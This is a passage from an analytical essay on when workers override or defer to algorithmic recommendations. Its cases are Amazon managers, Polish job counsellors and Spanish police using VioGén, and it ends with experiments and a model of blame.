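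The managers also worked around Amazon's forecasts of how many parcels would arrive, and some kept their own spreadsheets. One put the error rate at up to 50% and said his team covered the difference with extra leave or overtime, without telling senior managers. Another complained that headquarters ignored the weather, although everyone in his warehouse knew that a rainy summer in Germany meant more orders.

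In public, the managers mostly went along with the system. They led scripted meetings at the start of shifts and handed out tokens for good work, even when they found these rituals empty. One was reprimanded for asking awkward questions at a meeting, and another had learned to stay quiet.

The interviews are good evidence that managers sometimes side with workers against a metric and that doing so can damage a manager's career, but they are weaker evidence of how often this happens. People tend to remember their own kindness, and a manager who accepted one story about a broken computer may have rejected several others. The study also does not include the workers' side of these conversations.

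### Whether leniency keeps the system running

*The Algorithm's Middlemen* argues that managers who soften the system's effects also help preserve it. When they quietly correct a bad forecast, parcels go out on time and headquarters concludes that the forecast was good enough. Excusing workers who miss targets also makes the targets seem more tolerable, so people have less reason to protest. The researchers ask whether human involvement can become a "moral alibi" for a form of control that would otherwise seem unacceptable.

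This argument is convincing for forecasts. The manager who covered forecast errors with leave and overtime said he avoided arguing with his superiors and could always explain the difference afterwards, so Amazon had little chance to learn that the forecasts were wrong.

The evidence about protest is weaker. The researchers did not compare lenient warehouses with strict ones, or ask workers whether leniency had made them less likely to complain. They also limit the argument to places like Poland's warehouses, where unions are weak and workers have few formal ways to challenge a metric. Even if they are right, a manager who tried to expose a bad target by refusing to excuse anyone would make the workers suffer for it.

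Managers could avoid much of this problem by recording their reasons. If a manager clears 12 minutes and notes that the conveyor had stopped, the worker is protected and Amazon has evidence that the figure was misleading. The researchers suggest that exceptions can become official procedure if managers make them often enough. But that is unlikely while managers expect trouble for admitting to them.

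### Managers who bypassed the staffing software

In July 2026, Business Insider reported, based on internal documents and Slack messages, that some American managers had been defying Amazon's staffing software. IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a summary by a Chinese technology site, describes the main programs, including DOPLERS, which calculates how many people each area needs, and Full Facility Load Balancing, which recommends moving workers between areas.

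Amazon's Load Balancing software checks staffing about every three minutes, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026). Company documents projected savings of nearly 7 million hours of labour and $193 million a year. Amazon later called those figures inaccurate and said they came from hypothetical models.

The managers ignored the software's recommendations, asked engineers to switch off its automatic controls, and kept more people in their areas than recommended. Amazon's documents also mention managers hiding hours by editing time records, as Cheon and Erickson's interviewee had described. Shortly after Amazon first tested a version of the software that enforced its recommendations, one manager asked for it to be turned off immediately and promised to explain later, and a product manager suspended the enforcement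 within minutes.

Managers said the software overreacted to brief lulls and took people away from urgent work. Suppose it detects fewer parcels reaching the packing area and recommends moving four of the 20 packers elsewhere. A manager who knows a late lorry is about to arrive would sensibly keep all 20. But a manager may also keep them because extra staff make it easier to hit a target, and the software would record an override in either case.

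Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don't like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026) quotes a manager who asked in a message whether the program understood that a tall, heavy man called Henry was "way better at chasing" than a small woman of 67 called Henrietta. The manager was worried about speed, and nobody reports asking Henrietta what she wanted to do. Knowing workers' physical differences could also spare Henrietta a job that might hurt her, but it could lead a manager to underestimate older women.

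Amazon concluded that managers' changes and habits could undermine even the best model's recommendations. It planned to limit how far managers could depart from the software, writing in one document, "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026." One of its measures of success was a fall in how often managers intervened.

Amazon told Business Insider that the premise of the outlet's report was wrong. It said it was testing the tools at a small number of American sites, that managers still made the final staffing decisions, and that the quotations came from an early planning document. It added that the Slack channel included only a handful of managers and existed to collect feedback on the pilot. It is therefore reasonable not to treat the messages as typical. But the documents still show what Amazon was considering, even if it did not enforce the software everywhere.

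Amazon also argued in its documents that it could not measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcing its recommendations. This is partly right, since nobody can observe what would have happened under a plan that a manager rejected. Researchers likewise cannot observe what jailed defendants would have done if judges had released them. But Amazon could enforce the recommendations on some randomly chosen shifts and leave managers free on others, then compare delays, injuries and hours worked. Setting a target for fewer interventions would not help Amazon identify which ones were mistakes.

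### Overrides for workers and overrides for output

Managers have clearly been willing to depart from Amazon's software, but only some of these departures were meant to help workers.

| What the manager did | Main beneficiary |
|---|---|
| Cleared idle time caused by a fault | The worker |
| Used company principles to defend someone with a poor assessment | The worker |
| Covered a bad forecast with overtime or leave | The warehouse's output |
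| Kept more staff than the software recommended | The area's output, though the pace may also have been easier |
| Edited time records to hide hours | The manager's own results |

The last three can affect workers differently. Someone who needs money may welcome overtime, while someone with a child to collect may not. Keeping extra packers might give each of them a slower afternoon, or leave another part of the building short-handed. In the accounts of the staffing software, managers talk about parcels, targets and who is good at which job, but they don't mention a worker asking to stay or move.

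A target may be right even when overriding it clearly helps the worker. A fast colleague may have to handle the parcels that a slow one leaves, and it may be fair to ask why someone has stopped working. But working fast can cause injuries. The Senate HELP Committee reports that an internal Amazon study, Project Soteria, recommended changing the company's discipline for slow work and its time-off policies to reduce injuries, and that Amazon's leaders refused. If the study was right, a manager who excuses a slow worker may sometimes prevent an injury as well as spare the worker a warning.

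### Requests for a chair, a break or lighter work

Workers' wishes are clearest when they ask for something specific. In March 2025, Willamina Barclay, a picker in Rochester, New York, learned that she was pregnant. She asked managers for a seat, extra breaks and no heavy lifting, according to a lawsuit that the nonprofit A Better Balance filed on 8 September 2026. The suit is a proposed class action on behalf of workers across the United States whose rights Amazon allegedly violated under the Pregnant Workers Fairness Act.

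Journalist Jenny Brown described the case that November in *'Delay, Deny, Discipline' Is Amazon's Real Pregnancy Policy, Workers Say* (Labor Notes, 2026) and *Pregnant Workers Say Amazon Is Violating Their Rights* (Jacobin, 2026). When Barclay felt lightheaded and pleaded for a seat, a manager allegedly refused because she had no approved accommodation, and allegedly told her that if she got one, he would "have to give everybody else a chair".

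Barclay's request clearly conflicted with the manager's decision, but no algorithm had recommended that she stand. The manager cited a rule about approval and a worry about treating everyone alike. Productivity targets may have made him less willing to let people sit, but that is a guess, and the lawsuit's account of the conversation doesn't mention her rate.

A computer record may have mattered more later. Amazon allowed Barclay four breaks a day, but allegedly counted her new breaks against her unpaid time off, a balance that grows by five minutes for each hour worked. A worker who has four ten-hour shifts a week and takes an hour of extra breaks in each earns 200 minutes and uses 240, so her balance shrinks even if she never misses a day. Amazon allegedly also deducted the time Barclay spent visiting HR to correct the problem and going to hospital with sharp pains. It fired her when the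 balance ran out.

This balance is simple arithmetic, not a prediction or recommendation, but it can harm a worker just as a risk score can. The important decision was to count protected breaks as absence. It is unclear whether a person or a program chose the category in Barclay's case, or whether anyone reviewed the total before Amazon fired her. If managers or HR staff could correct the entries and refused, they sided with the record against her. If they had no power to correct them, they were in much the same position as Arkansas's nurses.

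Other workers in Brown's article complained about people's judgment. Key'Asia, who worked at a warehouse near Wilmington, Delaware, said Amazon first rejected her doctor's note because it had an electronic signature. When she brought one signed in ink, managers said the signature looked fraudulent. Workers also said that when they asked for lighter duties, managers asked whether they were "safe to work". Those who said yes had to carry on as before, and Amazon put those who said no on unpaid leave. These allegations describe a harsh procedure, not deference to an algorithm.

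Software was more directly involved in an earlier failure of Amazon's leave system. During the pandemic, the system jammed and sent what the New York Times called a "blizzard" of job-abandonment notices. According to an excerpt in the AI Incident Database, HR and warehouse employees said staff scrambled to save the workers who received them. The same investigation, reprinted by the NZ Herald, described a related mix-up in which Ann Castillo saw an email announcing the return to work of her husband, who had fallen severely ill with Covid months earlier.

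The staff who tried to save those jobs sided with workers against an automated notice. But the notices came from a breakdown in an administrative system, so the episode is little evidence of whether staff would reject an output that seemed plausible. Most people would try to save a colleague's job from an obvious error, while a slow worker's rate looks more like a fair reason for a warning.

### Workers who thought an algorithm was fairer

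Workers may sometimes prefer to deal with an algorithm. UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap* summarises a field experiment by Bing Bai, Hengchen Dai and colleagues at a warehouse in the network of Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. In 2019 they followed 50 pickers for two weeks. Half received their lists of items from a manager. The others scanned a barcode to get theirs and believed an algorithm had assigned the work. An algorithm had actually written equally difficult lists for both groups.

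The pickers who thought an algorithm was in charge rated the process fairer. They also worked 17.9% faster, or 15.6% after adjustment for worker differences, time of day and workload. The gain was largest among people who cared most about fairness. A second field experiment had similar results. In an online experiment, more than 200 people in the United States who imagined themselves as warehouse pickers also found the algorithm fairer.

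The main experiment was small, and handing someone a list differs from having them scan a barcode in more than who seems to be in charge. But the result makes sense if workers suspect managers of giving their friends the easier lists. Cheon and Erickson's interviewees similarly worried about managers who corrected data for some people but not others. One interviewee who had helped assign work said she tried to vary each person's tasks, but on busy days she forgot and left someone picking for ten hours.

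The Alibaba managers only handed out lists and could not change an assignment, listen to an explanation or excuse a slow hour, so pickers lost nothing by preferring the algorithm. Barclay needed a manager who could make an exception. A worker can reasonably want a computer to assign the work and a person to decide what happens when she is too ill to do it.

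## Override records and experiments among other public officials

Amazon has not published how often its supervisors cancel automatic warnings, but officials in Poland and Spain have released override figures for two large public systems. Poland's system sorted unemployed people into groups, and Spain's scores the danger to women who report violence by a partner. Both begin with an interview, so the person affected can at least tell the worker what they want.

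### How Poland sorted unemployed people

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a computer questionnaire to sort each registered unemployed person into one of three profiles. People in profile I, rated most employable, could get job offers and sometimes other help. Profile II gave access to the widest range of help, including training and subsidised jobs. People in profile III, rated least employable, could join only special programmes that local offices rarely ran.

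*Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) reconstructs the calculation from ministry documents. The software answered eight of the questionnaire's 24 questions from existing data, such as the person's age and education, and a counsellor filled in the other 16 during the interview. Each answer earned between 0 and 8 points, with more points for lower employability. The software added the points into two totals, "distance from the labour market" and "readiness" to enter it, multiplied them by set coefficients and compared the results with fixed boundaries.

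The ministry had chosen the formula to put about 20% of people in profile I, 60% in profile II and 20% in profile III, a target it later changed to 15–70–15, without estimating anyone's chances of finding work. A counsellor who accepted a profile was therefore partly accepting a decision about how to ration help. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from the German internet research institute HIIG, reports that the actual split differed from both targets, with 2% in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III.

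The ministry advised counsellors to hide the answer options because it feared that people would manipulate the result. A counsellor might ask a man what he was ready to do to improve his chances of finding work, without telling him that the options included moving house or commuting for more than an hour and a half. If he said he would commute that far for a good wage, the counsellor had to decide whether to count that as a yes. The man could not see which box the counsellor ticked, and some people left without knowing that they had a profile.

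### How rarely counsellors changed a profile

Counsellors could replace the software's choice with their own. About half (49.3%) did so at least once, but they changed only 0.58% of all profiles, according to ministry figures cited by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur put the share at "below 4 per cent", and it is unclear why the figures differ. Both are far below the override rates of New York's judges.

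To change a profile, the counsellor had to type a justification, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded every change. The ministry could inspect those changes. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for each counsellor. The average profiling interview that December lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask.

Job centres rarely overrode the tool, even though many doubted its usefulness. In a 2016 survey of 327 job centres, nearly 45% said profiling did not help them direct assistance better, and another 21% found it hard to say whether it was useful. The government reported these results in a memorandum published by the Sejm, the lower house of Poland's parliament. People's reliance on computers is usually explained by cognitive limits, but *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) finds that policy, the organisation, professional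 norms and the technology also affected how well Polish staff could oversee the system.

### Whose side the Polish counsellors took

Two low override rates can allow very different conclusions about disputes. Suppose counsellors profile 1,000 people, and 50 of them ask for help that their profile rules out. At an override rate of 0.58%, counsellors change about six profiles. Even if all six belong to people who objected, the original profile stands in 44 of the 50 disputes, or 88%. At 4%, counsellors change 40 profiles, so the original could stand in as few as 10 disputes.

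The real number of disputes is unknown, and people could hardly object to a profile they didn't know. But GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that some unemployed people submitted formal complaints and tried to manipulate the system.

A low profile was sometimes welcome. Profile III excluded people from most help but also freed them from having to look for work. Anyone registered as unemployed received free public health insurance, and staff believed that many people in profile III had registered only for that. Leaving a woman in profile III gave her what she wanted if staff were right about her, but she lost her chance of training if they were wrong. "I don't waste my time and I don't waste hers", said one counsellor, who was glad to have short meetings with people in profile III.

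The recorded changes also exclude cases where counsellors influenced the result by choosing particular questionnaire answers. One question covered what made it hard for someone to find work, but its 22 options did not include homelessness. One counsellor chose "too much competition" for a homeless person if the main problem seemed to be the lack of an address. Another approach was to make sure the person ended up in profile III whatever the automated score. HIIG reports that some staff adjusted a profile to match what the unemployed person expected, while many treated the computer's result as final.

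In its training material, the ministry told counsellors that they could change a profile when they sensed that someone's attitude did not match their answers. A counsellor might use this to help a discouraged man who had overstated his readiness to work, or to mark down a woman who seemed insincere. The published count of overrides does not separate changes that gave people more help from those that gave them less.

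*Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) gives another reason not to dismiss a low override rate. In a simulation using a standard machine-learning dataset, human reviewers could substantially change overall results even when they were allowed to alter only a limited share of recommendations. A few changes can matter a great deal to a small group if reviewers concentrate them there. The simulation doesn't show that Polish counsellors did this.

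### How the Polish scheme ended

The scheme ended after a court case about personal data. In *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed* (2018), the Constitutional Tribunal struck down the provision that let a minister regulate profiling and set it to lapse after 12 months. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur explain that the constitution required parliament to specify by statute which data the state could use.

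The tribunal upheld the lack of a separate appeal against a profile, the part of the case that mattered most to people who disagreed with theirs. According to the government's memorandum, a person who refused profiling lost unemployed status for 120 days the first time, 180 days the second and 270 days after that.

The government abandoned profiling in 2019 rather than try to rewrite the data rules. It cited the job centres' complaints and an audit that found unemployed people had trouble understanding some of the questions. Counsellors still had to ration help, but they no longer had to match it to a profile.

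### How Spanish police score the danger to women

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a current or former partner, a police officer interviews her, checks other evidence and answers a set of questions in a system called VioGén. The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) describes a version with 35 questions, including ones about weapons, jealousy and whether the violence was escalating. The software rated the risk of another attack as negligible, low, medium, high or extreme. The protection offered for a low rating was mainly follow-up calls, while an extreme rating could bring 24-hour surveillance.

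The score also affects decisions outside the police station. The officer sends it to the prosecutors and judges who will handle the case, as AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* explains. The police later repeat the assessment to see whether the danger has changed.

Officers may overrule the software, but officials told The New York Times that officers accept its scores about 95% of the time. The officials did not say whether officers mostly raised or lowered the other 5%, and the rate doesn't show how often women asked for more protection than their score allowed.

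Officers have practical reasons to rely on a score. A commander in Seville said his teams received about 20 new cases a day and could not guard every woman. In some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims. An officer who raises one woman's score may have less time for another, so following the tool can be a way to protect the women it rates as most in danger.

### When a woman's fear exceeds her score

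Stefany González Escarraman went to the police near Seville in 2016 after her husband punched and choked her. VioGén rated her risk as negligible. The next day she asked a court for a restraining order, and the judge refused, citing the score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. About a month later her husband stabbed her to death. In 2020 her family won a case against the state for failing to assess the danger properly and to protect her.

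This dispute is fully documented, including the request, the adverse score and the judge's decision to follow the score. The judge also had another reason for refusing, so it is impossible to know whether the judge would have granted the order if the score had been higher.

In 2022, Lobna Hemid received a low risk score after her husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. The police accepted the score and sent her home without further protection. She won a restraining order a few days later, but her family and friends said her husband largely ignored it. Her brother-in-law asked her public lawyer for help and said he was told that the police "won't do anything, it has a low risk score". Her husband killed her seven weeks after the first attack. The score seems to have discouraged her brother-in-law's request for help before it reached the police.

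A woman may fear greater danger than even a medium risk score indicates. Diss and Wilson (2025) report in *Spain uses an algorithm to rank how safe women are* that Lina Guillen went to the police in January 2025 fearing for her life. The algorithm, VioGén, rated her at medium risk. Her cousin said she wanted to change the locks, according to the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*. Three weeks later, her former partner allegedly used his key to enter her home, and she died in a fire there.

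A woman can sometimes change her score by giving the police more information. A woman called Luz, who lived in a village in southern Spain, received several low scores because she was too frightened and ashamed to tell officers everything, and she knew some of them personally. With help from a specialist lawyer, she eventually got an extreme score and round-the-clock protection. No officer needed to override the tool, so the official record would show officers agreeing with it both when they underestimated her danger and when they protected her.

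Cases that end in a killing attract reporters, so they are a poor guide to how officers usually respond. Of 98 killings in judicial reports that The New York Times analysed, 55 victims (56%) had negligible or low scores, compared with 83% of women in active cases in 2024. The years differ, but the lower share among those killed suggests that the scores contain some useful information.

The interior ministry objects to judging VioGén by these deaths, because some happened more than a year after the first assessment and others involved a different partner. It says repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to 15% since 2007. That is a large improvement, but police training, the law and women's willingness to report may also have changed over the same period. The ministry has also refused to let outsiders audit the algorithm.

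### What the redesign changed

Spain announced an overhaul of its domestic violence system in January 2025 after questions about its effectiveness, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), the order that created VioGén-2, took effect on 30 June. It replaced six earlier orders and gave police rules for especially complex cases, such as those involving children at risk or men who had abused several women.

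The new system drops the lowest rating, formally called "No Apreciado", as El Periódico de Ceuta's *Incremento en la protección policial a madres víctimas de violencia de género* reports. Each of the four remaining levels (low, medium, high and extreme) has compulsory protection measures, according to the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Datos Estadísticos Sistema VioGén* (2025).

A woman in Escarraman's position could no longer receive an official finding of negligible risk, and a judge may find it harder to treat a score as evidence that she is safe. But a woman rated low who wants patrols outside her home still needs a higher score or an officer willing to override the low one. Renaming the lowest level would help her little if the police offered the same follow-up calls.

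Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI influences decisions, suggests that people state their own decision before seeing the computer's. If officers did this with VioGén, the police would have a record of how often the score changed an officer's mind, which the 95% figure doesn't measure. The officer could also record how much danger the woman thought she was in.

### Experiments on automation bias and selective adherence

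An experiment can vary the advice while keeping the rest of the case the same. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three such experiments in the Netherlands. Participants decided on teachers' employment contracts using a prediction of how well a teacher would perform and other information that gave them reason to doubt it.

The first study, with 605 participants, tested for automation bias. Some participants were told that a prediction came from an algorithm, and others that an equivalent prediction came from a human expert. Participants did not defer more to the algorithm than to the expert. A second study of 904 people found the same.

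This is good evidence against a special trust in computers, at least for this task, but weaker evidence that people checked the advice properly. If 70% of participants followed a doubtful algorithm and 70% followed an equally doubtful expert, the comparison would show no automation bias, but most participants would still have followed doubtful advice, and a teacher who lost a job because of it would be harmed whether it came from an algorithm or a person.

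The second study also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a negative prediction when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's group. This pattern, called selective adherence, occurred whether the advice came from the algorithm or the expert.

The third study repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants. It again found no sign of automation bias, but this time it found no selective adherence either. The study took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but officials may also have answered more carefully because they recognised what the researchers were testing. The result does not show that civil servants would behave as well when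 they are busy and the scandal is several years behind them.

### Experiments with risk scores

Green, who later surveyed policies on human oversight, ran experiments with Yiling Chen on how people use risk scores. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), online participants read descriptions of criminal defendants and estimated how likely each was to miss court or be arrested again. Some also saw an algorithm's estimate.

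Participants who saw the algorithm's score still predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone, and they were poor at judging either its accuracy or their own. Seeing the score also raised their estimates for Black defendants and lowered them for white ones. People's responses to an algorithm can therefore produce a racial gap even if its designers have checked the scores for bias.

A later experiment covered decisions as well as predictions. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) had 2,140 members of the public decide whether to release defendants or approve government loans for home improvements. Both decisions involve more than risk, since a judge should also consider a defendant's liberty and a loan programme exists partly to help people who might struggle to borrow elsewhere.

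Seeing a risk score improved participants' predictions but also changed how much weight they gave to risk. In the bail task they became more sensitive to increases in risk, which widened the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In the loan task they became more cautious, which reduced government aid by 8.3%.

The second result is worrying for loan applicants, because an official could predict an applicant's chance of repayment more accurately and still become less willing to help her. This could happen without the official obviously deferring to the tool, since seeing a score can make avoiding risk seem like the main purpose of the job. However, Green and Chen's participants were not public servants, and the field evidence on judges shows that professionals may ignore a score or be much harsher than it recommends.

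### The missing experiment

None of these experiments varied what the affected person wanted. The trials in Colorado and Pennsylvania didn't either, although they involved current child welfare staff and real cases. The research lacks an experiment that varies both the recommendation and the person's request.

Job counsellors would be suitable participants, because they usually meet their clients and can grant some of their requests. Each counsellor would read several realistic files and watch a short interview with an actor playing the client. The counsellor would then decide whether to send the client on a training course. Researchers would randomly vary whether the tool recommended the course, recommended against it or gave no advice, and whether the client wanted the course, did not want it or expressed no preference.

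Here are invented results, showing the percentage of clients sent on the course.

| | Client wants the course | Client does not want it | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tool recommends the course** | 90% | 55% | 75% |
| **Tool recommends against it** | 60% | 20% | 35% |
| **No recommendation** | 80% | 35% | 55% |

When a client wants the course and the tool recommends against it, counsellors side with the client 60% of the time. Without a recommendation, 80% of these clients would have got a place. So of every 100 such clients, 20 miss out because of the tool, and another 20 would have been refused anyway.

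The researchers should also vary what the client says. Some clients would only ask for the course, while others would add a relevant fact, such as an employer's promise of a job for anyone who completes it. If only the second group got the course more often, counsellors would be responding to the new information and giving little weight to the wish itself. In some files, the tool would have used a wrong employment record and the client would point this out, to test whether speaking to a human helps a person correct a mistake.

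Researchers could require half of the counsellors to justify in writing any departure from the tool, as in Poland, and let the other half change the result with one click. If the second group overrode the tool much more often, that would suggest that some apparent trust in the tool was reluctance to do extra work.

The experiment would need roughly 3,500 decisions, or 440 counsellors judging eight files each. That allows about 390 decisions in each of the table's nine cells, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points around a rate of 50% at the usual significance level. It would need somewhat more in practice, because decisions by the same counsellor tend to resemble one another.

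Actors cannot lose their benefits or return the next day to complain, so counsellors might be more generous or more careless with them than usual. A job centre could follow up with a trial on real cases. In a randomly chosen group of cases, staff would record the client's request and their own provisional decision before opening the score, while in the rest they would see the score first. Every client would still get an interview and a human decision, and the job centre could see whether recording these first made staff more likely to grant the request.

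## Why workers take one side: effort, blame and measured performance

Poland's job counsellors kept more than 96% of the profiles their software produced, while New York's judges rejected 70% of release recommendations in violent felony cases. The table compares nine systems on features that might explain such differences.

| System | Was the person heard? | Who could override | What an override cost | Which way overrides ran |
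|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny hotline | No | Screener, with approval to drop a high-risk report | Extra work | Both ways, but fixes to faulty scores mostly added investigations |
| Wisconsin foster care | Foster parents yes, children hardly | Caseworker, by changing answers | Little | Mostly towards higher pay for foster parents |
| New York bail | Through a lawyer | Judge | Possible blame for a missed hearing or new crime | Mostly against defendants |
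| Sepsis alerts | Seldom recorded | Physician; a nurse often needed one | For a nurse, an argument or possible discipline | Mostly dismissed alerts |
| Arkansas home care | Yes | Nobody | Not possible | None |
| naviHealth | Yes | Coordinator to extend care, physician to end it | Managers' questions, a missed target | No published count |
| Amazon pace tracking | If the worker explained | Manager or HR | Extra work, friction with HR | Both ways, no published count |
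| Polish job centres | Yes, without seeing the answer options | Counsellor | A typed reason, which the software logged | Direction unpublished |
| Spanish police | Yes | Officer | Less time for other women | Direction unpublished |

Whether workers heard from the people they served made less difference than one might expect. Arkansas's nurses interviewed every client but could not add an hour of care. Allegheny's screeners almost never hear from a parent, and child welfare staff across the United States often decide without visiting or speaking to the family (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018). Yet Allegheny's screeners decided not to investigate about a third of the families the tool marked for investigation.

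Workers' power to override the algorithm and the burden of using that power seem to matter more. But these systems also differ in their laws, their stakes and how researchers counted overrides, so comparing them can suggest causes without proving them.

### Defaults and extra approvals

The best evidence for effort as a cause comes from Poland. Counsellors there had to type a justification during a five-minute interview to change a profile, and few made changes.

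Allegheny County is evidence against this explanation, because staff there dropped many high-risk reports even though they needed a supervisor's approval each time. Workers will evidently take an extra step when they have a reason to and their supervisor tends to agree.

Effort may also matter because workers can't override every recommendation they dislike. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) treats overrides as a limited budget that a caseworker uses over time. Suppose a caseworker in a homelessness service can override the standard rule once, today or tomorrow, to move a household from an emergency shelter to better housing. Half of the time an override would gain nothing, and otherwise it would gain 10 points of welfare on average. Saving the override for tomorrow is therefore worth 5 points on average, so the caseworker should use it today only for a household that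 would gain more than that.

If a few households would gain enormously, the caseworker should wait for them, but there is little reason to wait if most would gain about the same.

Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from St. Louis. Caseworkers more often overrode the usual assignment to place someone in a type of housing when people had recently left it, freeing places. They also made more overrides on Mondays and early in the financial year. Staff schedules could explain the timing. The researchers also inferred the usual rule from past assignments, so the caseworkers may not have seen their decisions as overrides. Still, the records suggest that the same request can succeed or fail depending on when someone makes it.

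### Blame when an override goes wrong

The strongest evidence that workers side with an algorithm to avoid blame comes from Kentucky's bail law. Judges there could already hear each defendant's risk level, so a recommendation that only conveyed information should not have changed their decisions. But Albright found more lenient decisions at every risk score that qualified for the lenient recommendation, as one would expect if the recommendation protected judges from blame.

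In Albright's model, judges care about how their decisions look to others. Releasing someone who then commits a crime looks like a mistake and badly damages the judge's reputation. Jailing someone also damages it, because nobody can confirm that jail was necessary. A lenient recommendation reduces the damage from a bad release, and defying a harsh one may increase it. Albright cites a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal after a person released on low bail committed a lethal crime. Part of the complaint was that the bail did not match the risk assessment.

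Experiments with mock jurors have measured this kind of blame in medicine. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality. For a missed brain bleed, 56% sided with the patient when AI wasn't mentioned, half when an AI system had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it and the radiologist disagreed.

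The verdict also depended on whether the radiologist had read the scan before seeing the AI's warning. In a later experiment with 282 people, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, nearly 75% found that a radiologist had failed in their duty after reading the scan only once, with the warning already in view. That fell to 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, argues that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that this leads to extra tests and anxiety for patients.

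The public may not judge officials in the same way. In survey experiments, Americans read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian. They blamed the judge slightly more if an algorithm had given advice, whether or not the judge followed it. This difference disappeared in a further experiment. Judges may still act on a fear of blame, even if that fear is mistaken.

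Bail decisions in the mid-Atlantic city are harder to explain by fear of blame. Angelova and colleagues found that judges there rejected 54% of the algorithm's recommendations to detain, although releasing a defendant against such a recommendation should expose a judge to the most blame. That fear may still have influenced some judges, but it didn't decide most of these cases.

### Targets that measure agreement

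Targets make agreeing with a tool part of a worker's job. The clearest example is naviHealth, where coordinators had the authority to approve another week of care but could miss the 1% target by using it.

Workers can have a high agreement rate without such a target. Spain's police officers accept about 95% of the scores they receive, and nobody has reported a target for them. Heavy caseloads may be enough to produce that rate.

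Targets can also lead workers to go against a tool. Amazon wanted managers to intervene less in its staffing software, but it also measured their output, and some kept more people than the software recommended to meet their output targets. To predict what a manager will do, it helps to know every performance measure that affects the manager's career, including those unrelated to the algorithm.

### Trust in the tool's accuracy

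Duke's rapid response nurses are the best evidence that workers can side with a tool because they believe in it. They kept phoning sceptical physicians about its scores, and fear of blame or a wish to avoid effort is unlikely to explain that.

Many Polish job centres doubted that profiling was useful, yet their counsellors left nearly all the profiles unchanged. Workers' compliance with an algorithm is therefore poor evidence that they trust it.

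Workers can also find a tool useful without doing what it seems to suggest. In the Colorado trial, high scores did not make teams more likely to investigate. But *Better Together?* reports that teams with the tool shifted their investigations towards children at greater risk in ways the score did not measure. They used the tool as one source of information among several.

Experiments have given mixed results on whether people trust a computer more than a colleague. The Dutch studies of teachers' contracts found no sign that they do. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as coming from either a human or an AI system. When the score was too harsh, the experts' corrected marks were 22% further from the objective rating if the label said AI. The tasks differ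 enough that both results may be correct.

### A model of recommendations that change preferences

Economists usually treat a recommendation as information. A judge who learns that an algorithm rates a defendant as dangerous revises their own estimate of the danger and then decides. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) add that the recommendation changes how bad a mistake is for the judge.

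In the model, a worker chooses between a safe action, such as jailing a defendant or ordering a medical test, and a risky one, such as releasing the defendant or skipping the test. The worker and the algorithm each have information the other lacks. Needless safe actions and risky actions that end badly carry separate penalties, and the worker suffers an additional personal penalty if the mistake also went against the algorithm's recommendation.

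This extra penalty could come from an audit, a lawsuit or public anger. It could also come from loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. The worker treats the recommended action as the baseline, so getting a worse result than that action would have produced feels like a loss. If loss aversion is the reason, a worker might be reluctant to override a tool even if nobody would find out.

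McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a larger extra penalty for mistakes made by overriding a recommendation makes workers follow recommendations at least as often, and usually more. Decisions then get worse on average, because workers stop acting on information the algorithm lacks. In some settings, giving the worker a recommendation leads to worse decisions than giving none. The problem is greatest when the worker is unsure, because a worker who is certain of the right answer doesn't fear a mistake and can ignore the tool.

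The model suggests changing the tools as well as how managers treat staff. If workers follow adverse recommendations too readily, the algorithm should issue them less often. It could also return "don't know" in borderline cases, so that workers have no recommendation to defy. Withholding a score gives workers less information, but this can be worthwhile if the score would mostly have discouraged them from using their own information.

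### The point at which a worker says yes

A simplified version of the model, with invented numbers, shows how blame could change a decision. A worker must grant or refuse a request, such as a defendant's request for release. Let *p* be the chance of harm that the worker believes would follow if they granted it, after taking account of everything they know, including the tool's output. There are three costs:

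- *F* is the cost of a needless refusal.
- *H* is the cost of harm after granting the request.
- *B* is the added blame if that harm follows the worker's defiance of an adverse recommendation.

Granting the request has an expected cost of *p*(*H* + *B*), and refusing it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*. The worker grants it when the first is smaller, which means when

*p* < *F* / (*F* + *H* + *B*)

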